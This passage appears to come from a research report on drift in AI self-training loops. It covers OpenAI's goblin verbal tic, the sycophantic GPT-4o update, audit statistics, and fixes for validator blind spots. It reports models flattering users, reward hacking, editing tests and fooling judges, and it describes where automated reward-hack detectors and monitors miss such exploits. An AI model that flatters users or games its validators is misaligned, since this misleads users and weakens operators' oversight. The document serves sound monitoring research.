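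The evidence for the cause comes almost entirely from OpenAI, and parts of it are weaker than they look. The most striking figure is the concentration of goblins in Nerdy answers, but a prompt that asks for playful language might produce goblins without any special reward. The training figures suggest that the prompt mattered a lot. If mentions grew by the same proportion with and without the prompt, that stretch of training didn't change the ratio between the two conditions, so most of the 78-fold difference would have to come from the prompt itself or from earlier training. The concentration led OpenAI to look in the right place, but it doesn't show what the reward did.

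The audit of the reward is more direct because it compared answers to the same task. Still, answers with goblins may have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured that playfulness instead. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, phrases that tended to accompany good answers spread in much the same way. OpenAI could check whether the word itself raised the score by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in otherwise identical answers and scoring them again, but it reports no such test. If the reward favours a whole style, filtering out a list of animals may not prevent another tic.

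The best evidence for transfer beyond the Nerdy prompt is that the rates of creature words with and without that prompt rose in parallel during training. Another part of the training, such as a second reward that favoured vivid metaphors under any prompt, could have raised both rates. OpenAI's finding that the Nerdy reward stood out makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. A stronger test would be to train the same model twice, once with the Nerdy reward and once without, and count creature words in ordinary answers. OpenAI describes no such comparison and says only that the evidence, taken together, "suggests" transfer.

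The contribution of reused outputs is the least certain. OpenAI found "many" examples with creature words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data but doesn't say how many, what share of the data they made up, or which model wrote them. It also doesn't report a version of GPT-5.5 trained without them. The loop it describes is plausible and consistent with the increase in a model that never had the Nerdy option, but the size of the effect is unknown.

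Bogdanovici makes a similar criticism in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, noting that OpenAI gives no absolute rates or confidence intervals and doesn't separate the effects of the prompt, the reward and the fine-tuning data. She adds that users may also have contributed by picking up the model's vocabulary and repeating it in their own messages. Other commentary, such as *The Goblins Are the Paperclips*, relies on OpenAI's figures, so its agreement with the company is not independent confirmation.

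Before OpenAI published its account, users had proposed other causes. In the Hacker News thread *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, started by pants2, one commenter pointed to engineers' slang. Phrases like "gremlins in the machine" express a lot of hidden complexity in a few words, which could make them useful in a model's explanations. Slang may well be why the model used creature words at all, but it doesn't explain why they became so much more common from one release to the next. It is also compatible with OpenAI's account, since training can reinforce only what a model already writes.

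*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports a later experiment, from outside OpenAI, that trained a model on creative writing with only a preference reward model as the validator. By the end, almost all of the model's stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. This supports the first half of OpenAI's explanation, that a reward amplifies a verbal tic. It provides less evidence about the second half, because the reward in this experiment applied to all the stories, while OpenAI's applied only under one prompt.

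If the Nerdy reward and the reused outputs were responsible, creature words should be rarer in models trained after the repair, but there is little public evidence to test this. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed material available up to 1 October and found few comparable measurements for the newest models. It describes a September note in which OpenAI discusses stock terms and awkward phrasing in two later models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The note gives goals for improvement and selected before-and-after examples, but no general rate of verbal tics.

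### The GPT-4o episode, when the feedback came from users

A year before the goblin post, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because it can favour agreeable answers.

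Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but changes that are harmless alone can cause harm together. Suppose the primary reward gives a frank answer 0.70 and a flattering one 0.60, while user feedback gives them 0.60 and 0.90. If feedback has 15% of the total weight, the frank answer still scores higher, by 0.685 to 0.645. If a second change shifts another 15% of the weight to signals that score the answers the same way as feedback, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.69 to 0.67.

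Other research suggests that people reward agreement even when it doesn't serve them. Wu and colleagues describe three experiments by Cheng and colleagues (2026) with 2,405 participants. Advice that validated the participants made them less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, yet they preferred and trusted the assistants that gave it. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who considers any use of thumbs-up data in training risky because its failures are poorly understood.

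Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on deployment tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the positive results and launched the update.

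The A/B tests were a poor check on this fault. Besides side-by-side preferences and usage, they measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which had just become a reward signal. If people click thumbs-up for flattery, a more flattering model will do better in both training and the test. The expert testers' judgement was more independent, though they hadn't identified sycophancy by name.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and completed it the next day. By Sunday it saw that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer post on 2 May, it added the details about the rewards and tests and promised to treat problems with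 a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. OpenAI called its analysis of the causes an early assessment, and the post, like the goblin account, includes no comparison of models trained with and without the suspect reward.

Users' clicks helped train GPT-4o toward sycophancy, and their approval in the A/B tests helped persuade OpenAI to release the update. The reward behind the goblins came instead from training for a personality, and users' complaints helped expose the result. OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update within days by returning to an earlier model. Retiring the Nerdy personality was just as simple, but creature words were already in the data for GPT-5.5 by then.

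## How to detect the drift

The Nerdy reward couldn't reveal the rise in creature words because it gave higher scores to answers that contained them. Every metric that relies on the loop's own validator has the same weakness. Acceptance rate, average score and win rate under the same judge all count a false accept as a success.

In the science loop, two kinds of answer add up to the acceptance rate:

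acceptance rate = (share of good answers × share of those accepted) + (share of bad answers × blind-spot rate).

Operators see only the overall acceptance rate, which combines accepted good answers with accepted bad ones. A rate of 90% could mean that every answer is good and the judge rejects a tenth of them, or that half the answers are bad and the judge accepts 90% of both kinds. In the 32-round example, the acceptance rate kept rising while good answers fell to about half of the output. Collecting more verdicts makes the rate more precise but doesn't show how much of it comes from bad answers. This is how the judge in the experiment by Rajput and colleagues could put the error near 3% when it was 14% to 32%.

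Separating the two parts requires an independent check, whose measurements of the target don't use the loop's validator and don't feed back into the loop.

### How many answers to check

The simplest independent check is to draw accepted answers at random and ask science teachers to grade them without seeing the judge's verdicts. If a share p of the accepted answers is bad, the chance that n random ones include at least one bad answer is

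1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 3% of the answers are bad, checking 99 of them gives a 95% chance of catching at least one. So if the teachers check 99 answers and find no errors, the operators can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%, but they can't conclude that it is zero.

Estimating the rate takes a larger sample. For a margin of m either way, at 95% confidence, the number of answers is

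n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m².

Estimating an error rate of 14% to within 3 points requires a sample of 514 answers, whether the loop has produced ten thousand answers or ten million. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 3% to 6% between two rounds requires about 750 answers from each round.

These figures assume that the teachers notice every error. If they miss three in ten, the sample of 99 has to grow to 142.

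To calculate the blind-spot rate, the share of bad answers that the judge accepts, the operators need to know how many bad answers it rejected as well as how many it accepted. Suppose the judge accepts 598 of the first 1,000 answers, and samples show that 9.7% of the accepted answers and 85% of the rejected ones are bad. The judge then accepted about 58 bad answers and rejected about 342, so the blind-spot rate is 58/400, or 14.5%. The same samples show that it also rejected about 60 of the 600 good answers.

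The people or models that grade the sample can also have blind spots. Chen, Zhu and Zheng write λ for the degree to which an auditor shares the validator's bias, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for the same judge used in the same way. If the rest of the auditor's error averages out to zero, the audit overstates the improvement by

λ × (rise in the validator's bias).

If drift has raised the judge's scores by 10 points more than quality justifies, and λ is 0.4, the audit overstates the gain by 4 points. A larger sample doesn't reduce this error. Using a judge from another company may not reduce it either, since Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a study in which a judge learned to accept wrong answers that models from other families also accepted. People can share a bias too. A teacher who learned the false account of lift at school would mark it correct, so the operators need a specialist to write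 the grading guide.

### Sampling by category

The errors a loop amplifies may be concentrated in a few topics, where a random sample contains too few answers to show a pattern. Operators can instead check a fixed number of answers from each topic and weight the results by that topic's share of the output.

| Topic | Share of accepted answers | Wrong in a sample of 30 | Contribution to overall error |
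|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 5% | 12 | 2.0 points |
| Other physics | 45% | 1 | 1.5 points |
| Chemistry and biology | 50% | 0 | 0 points |

The overall error rate is about 3.5%. Dividing the 13 errors by the 90 answers would give 14%. That is far too high, because flight makes up a third of the sample but only a twentieth of the output. A random sample of 90 would have contained four or five answers about flight, with perhaps two errors among them, and the operators might have dismissed those as bad luck.

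Difficulty is another useful way to divide the output. Gupta and Joshi describe a validator that wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. For programming loops, they report that an audit of 16 programs per exercise could predict where leaky tests would reward wrong code. Checking extra answers from among those the judge scores highest also makes sense, because repeated selection moves the output toward them.

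### Spending expensive checks where they could change a decision

*When Better Gets Worse* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called PIVOT-KG for operators who mainly want to know which of several new versions to adopt. It ranks the candidates with a score that is easy to compute and decides which of them deserve a resource-intensive evaluation.

Suppose the science loop has three retrained versions of its generator. According to the judge, version A is 4 points better than the current model, version B is 3.5 points better and version C is 6 points worse. In past comparisons, such estimates were usually off by a point or two. An expensive test of C would almost never change which version is chosen, but a test of A or B easily could.

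PIVOT-KG turns this reasoning into a calculation. It first learns from earlier cases how far the cheap score tends to be from the true improvement, and how the errors for different candidates are related. It then estimates the regret of choosing now, which is the true improvement of the best option minus that of the option chosen. Keeping the current model counts as an option. For each candidate, the method calculates

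value of a check = (expected regret now − expected regret after the check) / cost of the check.

It runs the most valuable check, updates its estimates for all the candidates, and repeats until the budget runs out.

In a driving simulation that allowed checks on four of eight candidates, average regret was 0.0055 with PIVOT-KG and 0.0435 when the candidates to check were chosen at random. With PIVOT-KG, regret fell from 0.046 to 0.009 in one simple poker game but barely changed in another, from 0.058 to 0.056. In an earlier driving test that allowed only one check, random choice had lower regret than PIVOT-KG, 0.0492 compared with 0.0718.

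The evidence comes entirely from simulated games and driving, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on text. In the driving tests, PIVOT-KG also corrected the scores of candidates it hadn't checked. The random rule apparently didn't, so some of PIVOT-KG's advantage may come from that correction. The method also needs earlier cases with both scores; the main driving test used 40. Operators still need a random sample to estimate the overall error rate, because the method chooses its checks deliberately.

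### Whether the score still follows quality

If an audit gives each answer a true score, the operators can test whether the judge's scores still follow quality. Sahoo and Shenk did this in their experiment on legal questions, using what they call the Goodhart Divergence Metric (GDM). It is the correlation between the proxy score and the true score over the last W outputs:

GDM = corr(proxy scores, true scores).

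A correlation near 1 means answers with higher proxy scores are also better. Near 0, the proxy score carries almost no information about quality, and below 0, higher scores go with worse answers. Sahoo and Shenk used a window of 128, and their run ended at −0.020. In a window that size, two unrelated scores would usually have a correlation within about 0.17 of zero, so they rightly treat the result as no relationship rather than a negative one.

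The correlation in that run stayed near zero for most of training because the proxy did not measure correctness, even at the start. With a better validator, the correlation can start high and then decline. The next table gives the correlation for the first five batches of the 32-round example, with acceptance and a good answer each counted as 1 and anything else as 0.

| Rounds completed | Acceptance rate | Good answers | GDM |
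|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.8% | 60.0% | 0.75 |
| 1 | 85.3% | 90.3% | 0.41 |
| 2 | 89.8% | 95.3% | 0.03 |
| 3 | 90.4% | 95.5% | −0.06 |
| 4 | 90.5% | 95.2% | −0.07 |

The GDM falls almost to zero while the answers are close to their best. The reason is that the next round changes the share of good answers by

(covariance of acceptance and quality) / (acceptance rate).

At launch this is 0.181/0.598, or 0.303, which matches the jump from 60.0% to 90.3%. Covariance and correlation always have the same sign, so a GDM near zero means another round of selection by this judge will bring almost no improvement. It doesn't mean the answers are already bad.

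A window of 128 is too small to distinguish the last three values in the table. Separating −0.07 from zero takes almost 800 graded answers. The operators would see the fall from 0.75 but could easily miss the change of sign.

Correlation also ignores overall levels. If the judge becomes more generous to every answer by the same amount, its average score rises without any improvement, but the correlation stays the same. To detect this, Sahoo and Shenk track a second quantity, the Regret Gap:

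regret gap = (rise in proxy score) − α × (rise in true score).

The factor α converts between the scales of the proxy score and the true score. Sahoo and Shenk fitted it on the first tenth of training, assuming that the two scores still moved together. By the end, the proxy score had risen 1.097 points more than the true score could explain, and this difference is the gap. The assumption is doubtful in this run, because accuracy on 84 test questions had already fallen from 50.0% to 33.3% between steps 15 and 45 of 476. It would be safer to fit α before the loop starts, on answers of known quality.

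Both statistics need a true score. The legal questions had yes-or-no answer keys, but explanations of lift have none, so the science loop can calculate the GDM only on answers that teachers have graded.

Sahoo and Shenk also tried a diagnostic that needed no true score. It rated how lawyerly an answer looked by its citations, jargon and length, which the proxy also rewarded. After training, the average rating was 0.98 out of 1, and both right and wrong answers scored near the maximum. A diagnostic built from the features a loop rewards can show that those features have increased, but not whether the answers are still right.

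### Cheaper warning signs

Teachers can't grade every answer, so operators also need signals a computer can calculate every round. These signals can show operators where to look, but none of them measures the target.

Length and word frequencies are the easiest to track. In the legal experiment, answers grew longer, citations rose from 0.06 to 0.61 per answer, and legal jargon terms rose from 0.09 to 1.08. Comparing every word's frequency with its frequency at launch can also reveal a habit that nobody thought to look for, such as the creature words. Among tens of thousands of words, some will double in frequency by chance, so the comparison needs a large sample and a minimum number of occurrences. Word counts will miss a false explanation that uses the same vocabulary as a true one, and will also pick up harmless changes of style.

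A jump in KL divergence from the starting model shows that the generator has changed quickly, as happened when the models trained on majority votes collapsed. But a lot can go wrong while the divergence is small. In the legal experiment, the logged divergence was still only 0.007 when accuracy had fallen by 17 points. The divergence also stays at zero in any loop that rewrites text or code without training the model.

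Variety can fall because the generator is losing rare correct answers. To check for this, Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting two success rates, one for a single attempt and one for at least one success in several attempts. If the first rises while the second falls, the model has become more consistent by dropping some correct answers. A loop can also drift while its output stays varied, because the generator can phrase the same misconception in many ways.

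Many teams track entropy as a quick measure of variety, but Gupta and Joshi advise against relying on it as a sign of healthy training. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability, regardless of which answer is right. A model that gives the right answer 60% of the time and a single wrong answer 40% of the time has an entropy of 0.67 nats over its answers, and so does a model with those percentages reversed. Entropy falls to zero when a model has learned the right answer to every question, but also when it has learned to answer "1" to everything.

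A second validator can reveal errors that the first one misses, as long as its scores aren't used in the loop. Rising disagreement between the two is a reason to have a person check the disputed answers. But agreement means little if both miss the same errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language-model judges together provided about as much information as two independent ones. In another study they review, a model trained against a reasoning judge also learned to fool the separate judge used as the standard.

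Operators can also test the judge by giving it answers that should fail, such as a blank answer or a single colon. In experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, one Llama judge accepted single symbols and stock opening phrases with no solution an average of 80.6% of the time, while an OpenAI reasoning model accepted them 6.0% of the time. The test costs almost nothing to run, but it only finds weaknesses that someone has thought to look for.

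Tracking individual questions can reveal losses that an average hides, like those of the models trained by majority vote. The operators keep a fixed set of questions with known answers, ask them again after each round, and count how many go from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. In the legal experiment, 141 of the 320 test questions went from right to wrong and only 4 went the other way.

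One attempt per question isn't enough to show that a model has lost the ability to answer it. A model that answers a question correctly 60% of the time will get it right in the first test and wrong in the second in 24% of comparisons, by chance alone. With ten attempts per test, the operators could count a question as lost if the number of correct answers falls from six or more to one or none. A model that still succeeds 60% of the time would meet that criterion in only about one in 940 comparisons. The method still misses errors on questions outside the fixed set.

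### How a check wears out

An independent check stops being independent when its results guide the loop. Suppose the operators try 20 versions of the generator's prompt, audit 514 answers from each, and keep the version with the lowest error rate. If every version has a true error rate of 14%, the lowest measured rate will be about 11% on average. Auditing a fresh sample from the chosen version would bring the estimate back to about 14%.

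In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show how large this effect can become. They generated 20,000 data points with 10,000 random attributes each and labelled every point by the equivalent of a coin flip. Half of the points were used for training and half were a holdout set, which analysts set aside to test a finished model. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label strongly enough, and in the same direction, in both halves, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier.

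The classifier's measured accuracy on the holdout set was over 63%, although no classifier can beat 50% on coin flips. Each surviving attribute had matched the holdout labels by chance, and combining 500 of them added up those chance matches.

Revealing less about each result keeps a holdout set reliable for longer. Dwork and colleagues bound the risk by counting the possible histories of feedback. If all the feedback so far fits into k bits, there are at most 2^k histories, and so at most 2^k choices the analyst could have made in response. The chance of being misled by the next test is then at most 2^k times what it would be with a fresh holdout set.

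Ten pass-or-fail results can form 1,024 different sequences. If a fresh test would mislead the operators once in 100,000 times, the risk after those ten results is at most about 1%. Ten scores on a 100-step scale can form 10^20 sequences, which is too many for this calculation to give a useful limit. If the operators see only pass-or-fail results and stop using the holdout set after a second failure, only 56 sequences are possible, and the limit falls to about 0.06%. The sealed audit by Guo and colleagues gave similarly coarse feedback.

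Dwork and colleagues also designed a reusable holdout called Thresholdout, which compares each measurement the analyst makes on the training data with the same measurement on the holdout set. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, the analyst receives the holdout value with some noise added, and the comparison counts towards a fixed limit. The number of measurements Thresholdout can check grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided that the number of differences exceeding the threshold grows no faster than roughly the square of that size. When the analyst in the coin-flip experiment used Thresholdout, they no longer overfitted to the holdout set.

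These guarantees describe the worst case. Chen, Zhu and Zheng note that studies of the ImageNet image benchmark and Kaggle competitions, which both reuse test data heavily, found less overfitting than the theory allows. They also describe REUSE, a rule by Sun and colleagues for deciding when a self-improving system may adopt a change. In live experiments, it cut the share of wrongly adopted changes from as much as 20.7% to zero. All these methods protect against chance errors in the sample, but not against a bias the auditor shares with the validator, which recurs in every fresh sample.

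### How well automated detectors do

A language model can also look for drift by reading outputs and flagging those that seem to exploit the validator. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested this on 517 coding sessions written by Claude Opus 4.5 and reviewed by three software engineers. The coding agent exploited its tests or instructions in 268 of the sessions and behaved properly in the other 249.

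The best detector, GPT-5.2, had a macro-F1 score of 0.45 when it saw one session at a time and 0.63 when it could compare ten. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of cases the detector finds, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for exploited and proper sessions, so a score of 0.63 doesn't mean the detector caught 63% of the exploits. On a set like this one, random guessing would score about 0.5, and a detector that caught one exploit in eight with no false alarms would score about 0.45. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved much like that second detector when it saw sessions one at a time, missing most exploits but flagging only real ones.

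Deshpande and colleagues also scored whether the models could name the type of each exploit they had detected. Scores ranged from 0.6 to 0.95 for mechanical tricks, such as changing a test, but only from 0 to 0.4 for exploits that depend on meaning or context, such as manipulating style or using leaked information. Because these scores only measure naming, they don't show what share of such exploits the models failed to notice. Still, all the errors in the science loop depend on meaning or context.

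The detectors tended to miss cases where the user in the session had accepted the work. They also missed cases where the agent openly admitted to a shortcut, and they often described exploits as ordinary poor engineering.

Comparing sessions helped most when the majority had no exploits, and the models got worse at naming exploits as exploited sessions became more common. This seriously weakens comparison as a way to monitor a loop, because a successful exploit spreads until little normal output is left to compare it with. Including saved outputs from the first round in every comparison should help, but adding more detectors may make little difference because the three best models gave the same verdict 90.9% of the time.

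The sessions were synthetic, and the models date from January 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Gupta and Joshi describe a more encouraging result from the experiment in which Wang, Hao and colleagues planted biases in a judge. An auditing agent that knew nothing about the judge flagged all six runs in which the model had learned to exploit the judge. Six runs is a small test, and the agent may have had an easier task, since a whole run contains much more evidence than one session.

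### A monitoring schedule for the science loop

Gupta and Joshi propose a protocol for reporting experiments with automatic validators, and much of it also works as a monitoring plan. They ask researchers to record the validator's exact version and settings and to report a trusted score beside the training score. They also ask them to measure false-accept and false-reject rates on the generator's own outputs at the start and end, partly because these rates can change greatly. A validator without an answer key recognised 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one.

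For the science loop, the schedule could look like this:

| When | What to measure | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Teachers' grades for 300 accepted and 300 rejected answers; the judge's version and settings; typical length, word frequencies and variety | Don't start if the judge accepts bad answers as often as good ones |
| Every round, by computer | Length, word frequencies, KL divergence from the starting model, variety, disagreement with a second judge, response to empty answers | After a sharp change, send 30 affected answers to the teachers |
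| Every round, by teachers | 100 random accepted answers | Stop if 12 or more are wrong |
| Every fifth round | The last five samples combined; 30 answers from each topic; 100 rejected answers; the fixed questions; a test of students | Stop if 40 or more of the 500 are wrong, or if students learn less than from an earlier version |
| At the end | The launch measurements again, for both the final version and the best earlier one | Release the better version |

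A change in one of the computer's measurements triggers a closer look instead of a stop, because each measurement can change for harmless reasons. The teachers should tell the people who tune the loop only whether to continue or stop, and should draw new answers each time, so that the audit stays useful for longer. An error that the teachers find can be repaired, but the question that revealed it should then be removed from the fixed set.

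The operators use the student test because even careful grading doesn't measure whether students understand the answers. They need about 175 students per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in test scores between two versions, so they can't run the test every round.

The two limits on wrong answers are for operators who will tolerate a 5% error rate. At that rate, 12 or more errors in 100 answers would occur by chance in about one round in 230, and 40 or more in 500 would be about as rare. If the true rate were 15%, a single round's sample would trigger a stop about 84% of the time.

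In the 32-round example, 9.7% of accepted answers are wrong at launch, so the limits should start with the second batch. The error rate averages 5.0% over the next five batches, and the loop continues. The average then rises to 8.0% after rounds 6 to 10 and 12.8% after rounds 11 to 15. If the teachers recognise every error, the two limits together would have a better than even chance of stopping the loop by round 10 and would almost certainly stop it by round 15. By then, the judge's acceptance rate would have risen from 90.4% after round 3 to 91.4%.

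## What slows or corrects the drift

When an independent check shows that a loop is drifting, the operators can use a remedy for one kind of failure, such as a length penalty, or one that applies to almost any loop. They can make the validator stricter, combine several validators, retrain the validator or limit how far the generator moves. For some tasks, they can also use an exact checker.

### A stricter validator

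A stricter validator passes fewer bad outputs but also rejects more good ones, so its value depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the harm from both in loops that train on accepted outputs.

In the first experiment, a 14-billion-parameter model wrote complete video games from one-paragraph briefs. A lenient validator opened each project in the game engine and accepted it if the engine exited normally, even when some of the code failed to load. A strict validator accepted only projects that launched without errors. The lenient validator accepted 887 of the starting model's 888 projects, and the strict one accepted 73.

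The researchers trained one copy of the model for each validator, using 67 projects from that validator and the same set of reference projects. They then asked each copy for types of game that were not in the training data. The share of projects that launched cleanly rose from 8.8% to 13.6% with the strict validator, but was 8.6% with the lenient one.

A second experiment tested the two kinds of error separately. A 4-billion-parameter model was trained on 944 correct solutions to programming exercises. Replacing a quarter of them with wrong programs lowered the model's success rate on new exercises by 1.58 percentage points. Withholding three-quarters of the correct solutions to each exercise, and filling their places with the remaining ones, lowered it by only 0.03 points, give or take about 0.7.

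The wrong programs did harm beyond taking the place of other programs. In a repeat of the experiment, leaving out a quarter of the programs lowered the score by about 0.9 points, a drop that could be due to chance. Replacing that quarter with wrong programs lowered it by 2.2 points.

Zhou and colleagues also varied the share of correct programs while keeping the total fixed. The model gained 7.4 points when every program was correct, 3.6 when half were, and 1.9 when a quarter were. Feng and colleagues' breakdown point would predict failure in the last case, but their derivation allows only two labels, so every wrong label for an item is the same. Programs can be wrong in many different ways, which probably explains why the wrong ones didn't overwhelm the correct ones.

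The main drawback of a strict validator is that the loop has to generate more candidates. In the games experiment, the validator accepted about one project in twelve. The loop needs fewer candidates as the generator improves. Generating more candidates doesn't make up for a lenient validator, however. On the programming exercises, raising the number of candidates from 8 to 32 added 1.62 points with a strict test and 0.31 with a lenient one, a gain indistinguishable from zero.

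Even the strict validator in the games experiment missed many failures, because a project can launch without being the game the brief describes. Over three rounds, the share of projects that launched cleanly rose from 8.8% to 42.2%. A separate language model, which played no part in training, judged which projects both launched and followed the brief. That share also rose, but much more slowly, from 5.0% to 14.4%. If both figures describe the same projects, the share of launching projects that followed the brief fell from 57% to 34%.

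False rejects did little harm in the programming experiment, but that doesn't hold for every loop. The experiment compared results over only one round, and nothing in its design linked the withheld programs to a particular style, but the science judge rejects good answers that are hard to read. Suppose a higher threshold lowers its acceptance of good answers from 90% to 60% but still passes every blind-spot error. The ratio of those errors to good answers then grows by a factor of 1/0.6 each round instead of 1/0.9, and the errors overtake good answers in round 7 instead of round 33. Raising the threshold helps only if the errors score lower than good work.

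### Why false rejects matter more in reinforcement learning

When a validator wrongly rejects a correct answer, filtered training loses one good example, which another can replace. Reinforcement learning instead gives that answer a low reward, which makes the model less likely to produce it.

Zhou and colleagues tested this difference by training the 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 50 exercises. In one condition the validator accepted 25% of wrong programs, and in another it rejected 25% of right ones. The signal factor J was 0.75 in both.

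| Measurement during training | No errors | 25% false accepts | 25% false rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of eight programs that all received the same reward | 48.8% | 36.7% | 14.1% |
| True success rate of the model's programs | 69.6% | 62.9% | 60.8% |

GRPO compares rewards within a group, so when all eight programs receive the same reward, the model doesn't change. If all eight are correct, a false reject gives one of them a lower reward than the rest, and the update pushes the model away from a correct program. A false accept can't affect that group because it contains no wrong programs.

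The balance between false rejects and false accepts therefore depends on how often the model writes correct programs. If 90% of its programs are correct, a validator that rejects 25% of correct programs misjudges an average of 1.8 in each group of eight, while one that accepts 25% of incorrect programs misjudges 0.2. If only 10% are correct, the averages are 0.2 and 1.8. This may explain why Rad and colleagues found false accepts more harmful in reinforcement learning, since their models' scores never rose much above 20.

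The evidence for a reversal is clearer during training than afterwards. On new exercises, models trained with false rejects scored 1.90 points lower than those trained with false accepts, but the 95% interval runs from 5.08 points lower to 0.96 higher. The experiment also compared errors only by their rate, and an exploitable false accept can do far more damage than the errors in either condition in the table.

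### Correcting rewards for known error rates

Operators who have measured a judge's error rates can adjust the rewards instead of the threshold. One correction replaces each verdict, counted as 1 or 0, with

corrected reward = (verdict − false-accept rate) / J.

The earlier judge passes 20% of bad answers and has a J of 0.7, so an accepted answer gets 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.29. Good answers then average exactly 1 and bad ones 0, as they would with a perfect judge.

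Gupta and Joshi describe a related correction that needs only the false-reject rate. In a test where the researchers made the validator reject correct answers in certain formats, the correction raised a model's score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real validators, similar corrections raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points in one study and by up to 6.7 in another.

The correction can't remove a blind spot, because it gives every accepted answer the same reward. An answer with the false account of lift always passes, so it gets 1.14 each time, while good answers average 1. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, a correction failed even when it used the true error rates, because the wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes. None of the studies they found had tested a correction against a false accept that a model could exploit.

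### Several validators

Operators can also have several judges check each answer and accept it only if every judge approves. Suppose each judge passes 15% of bad answers. If their errors are independent, two judges will both pass 2.25% of bad answers (0.15²), and four will all pass about 0.05%. But if 5% of bad answers contain a misconception that every judge shares, at least 5% will pass no matter how many judges there are.

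Rajput and colleagues simulated the favourable case. Each verifier approved everything in its own randomly placed region, which covered about 70% of the inputs. Four such regions overlap on about 0.7⁴, or 24%, of inputs, but the measured blind-spot rate fell only from 0.76 to 0.40 because the verifiers also passed some errors outside their regions. The error that reached users fell from 0.25 to 0.14, but every answer needed four checks. Rajput and colleagues warn that these figures depend on the simulation's geometry and won't transfer to other systems.

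Real judges are much less independent. The earlier finding that nine judges were worth about two comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which Gupta and Joshi review. A standard formula for correlated measurements shows how this can happen:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Nine judges are worth two votes when ρ is about 0.44. At that correlation, 100 judges would be worth only 2.3.

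In Kohli's study, better ways of combining the verdicts closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel, whose errors were correlated, and one with independent errors. In another study, a method that tries to model the shared causes of error beat majority voting on most benchmarks. Neither study used the combined verdict as a training reward.

Requiring unanimity can also make a shared blind spot worse. If four judges each accept 90% of good answers, and their false rejects are independent, only 66% of good answers pass all four. In the science loop, a misconception that all four judges accept would then overtake the good answers in round 9. Combining different kinds of validators, such as a language model and a rule, may reduce the overlap in their blind spots, but operators still have to measure how often both validators pass the same bad answers.

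Audits can add a validator that doesn't share the others' errors. In a second simulation, Rajput and colleagues sent a random 40% of items to a perfect checker and added the blind-spot errors it found to the training data. The delivered error fell only from 0.25 to 0.22.

Rajput and colleagues attribute the small effect to auditing items on which the verifier could already detect errors. Another likely reason is the student's limited ability, which more training data couldn't overcome. If the audit had also corrected the answers before users saw them, checking 40% of items would alone have reduced the error from 0.25 to about 0.15.

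Rajput and colleagues suggest auditing the items the verifier is least certain about, though they haven't tested this with real models. Such an audit could miss errors that the verifier confidently accepts.

### Retraining the validator

A validator that worked well on the generator's first outputs may fail on later ones. Operators can label recent outputs and train the validator on them. In the simulations of iterated reward-model training described earlier, this reduced overoptimisation, but the gains began to level off after three iterations. The main drawback is that each iteration needs a new set of trusted labels.

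Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, replace those labels with reference solutions. Their generator solves a problem, a validator accepts or criticises the solution, and the generator revises it, for up to 20 rounds. When the validator was untrained, its scores rose over the rounds while accuracy stalled.

During training, a second copy of the validator received each of the generator's attempts together with a reference solution, which made mistakes easier to find. The validator itself received only the attempt and learned to reproduce the copy's verdicts and criticism. After training, it no longer needed the references.

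The main experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as both generator and validator. When the trained and untrained validators accepted the same share of solutions, the trained validator accepted three to five times as many correct ones. On science questions that the generator had initially answered correctly less than 20% of the time, accuracy after revision was 42.4% with the trained validator and 11.4% with the untrained one.

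Part of the improvement came from better criticism rather than fewer false accepts. When the researchers supplied perfect verdicts on math problems, the trained validator's comments still added 3.2 points more than the untrained validator's did.

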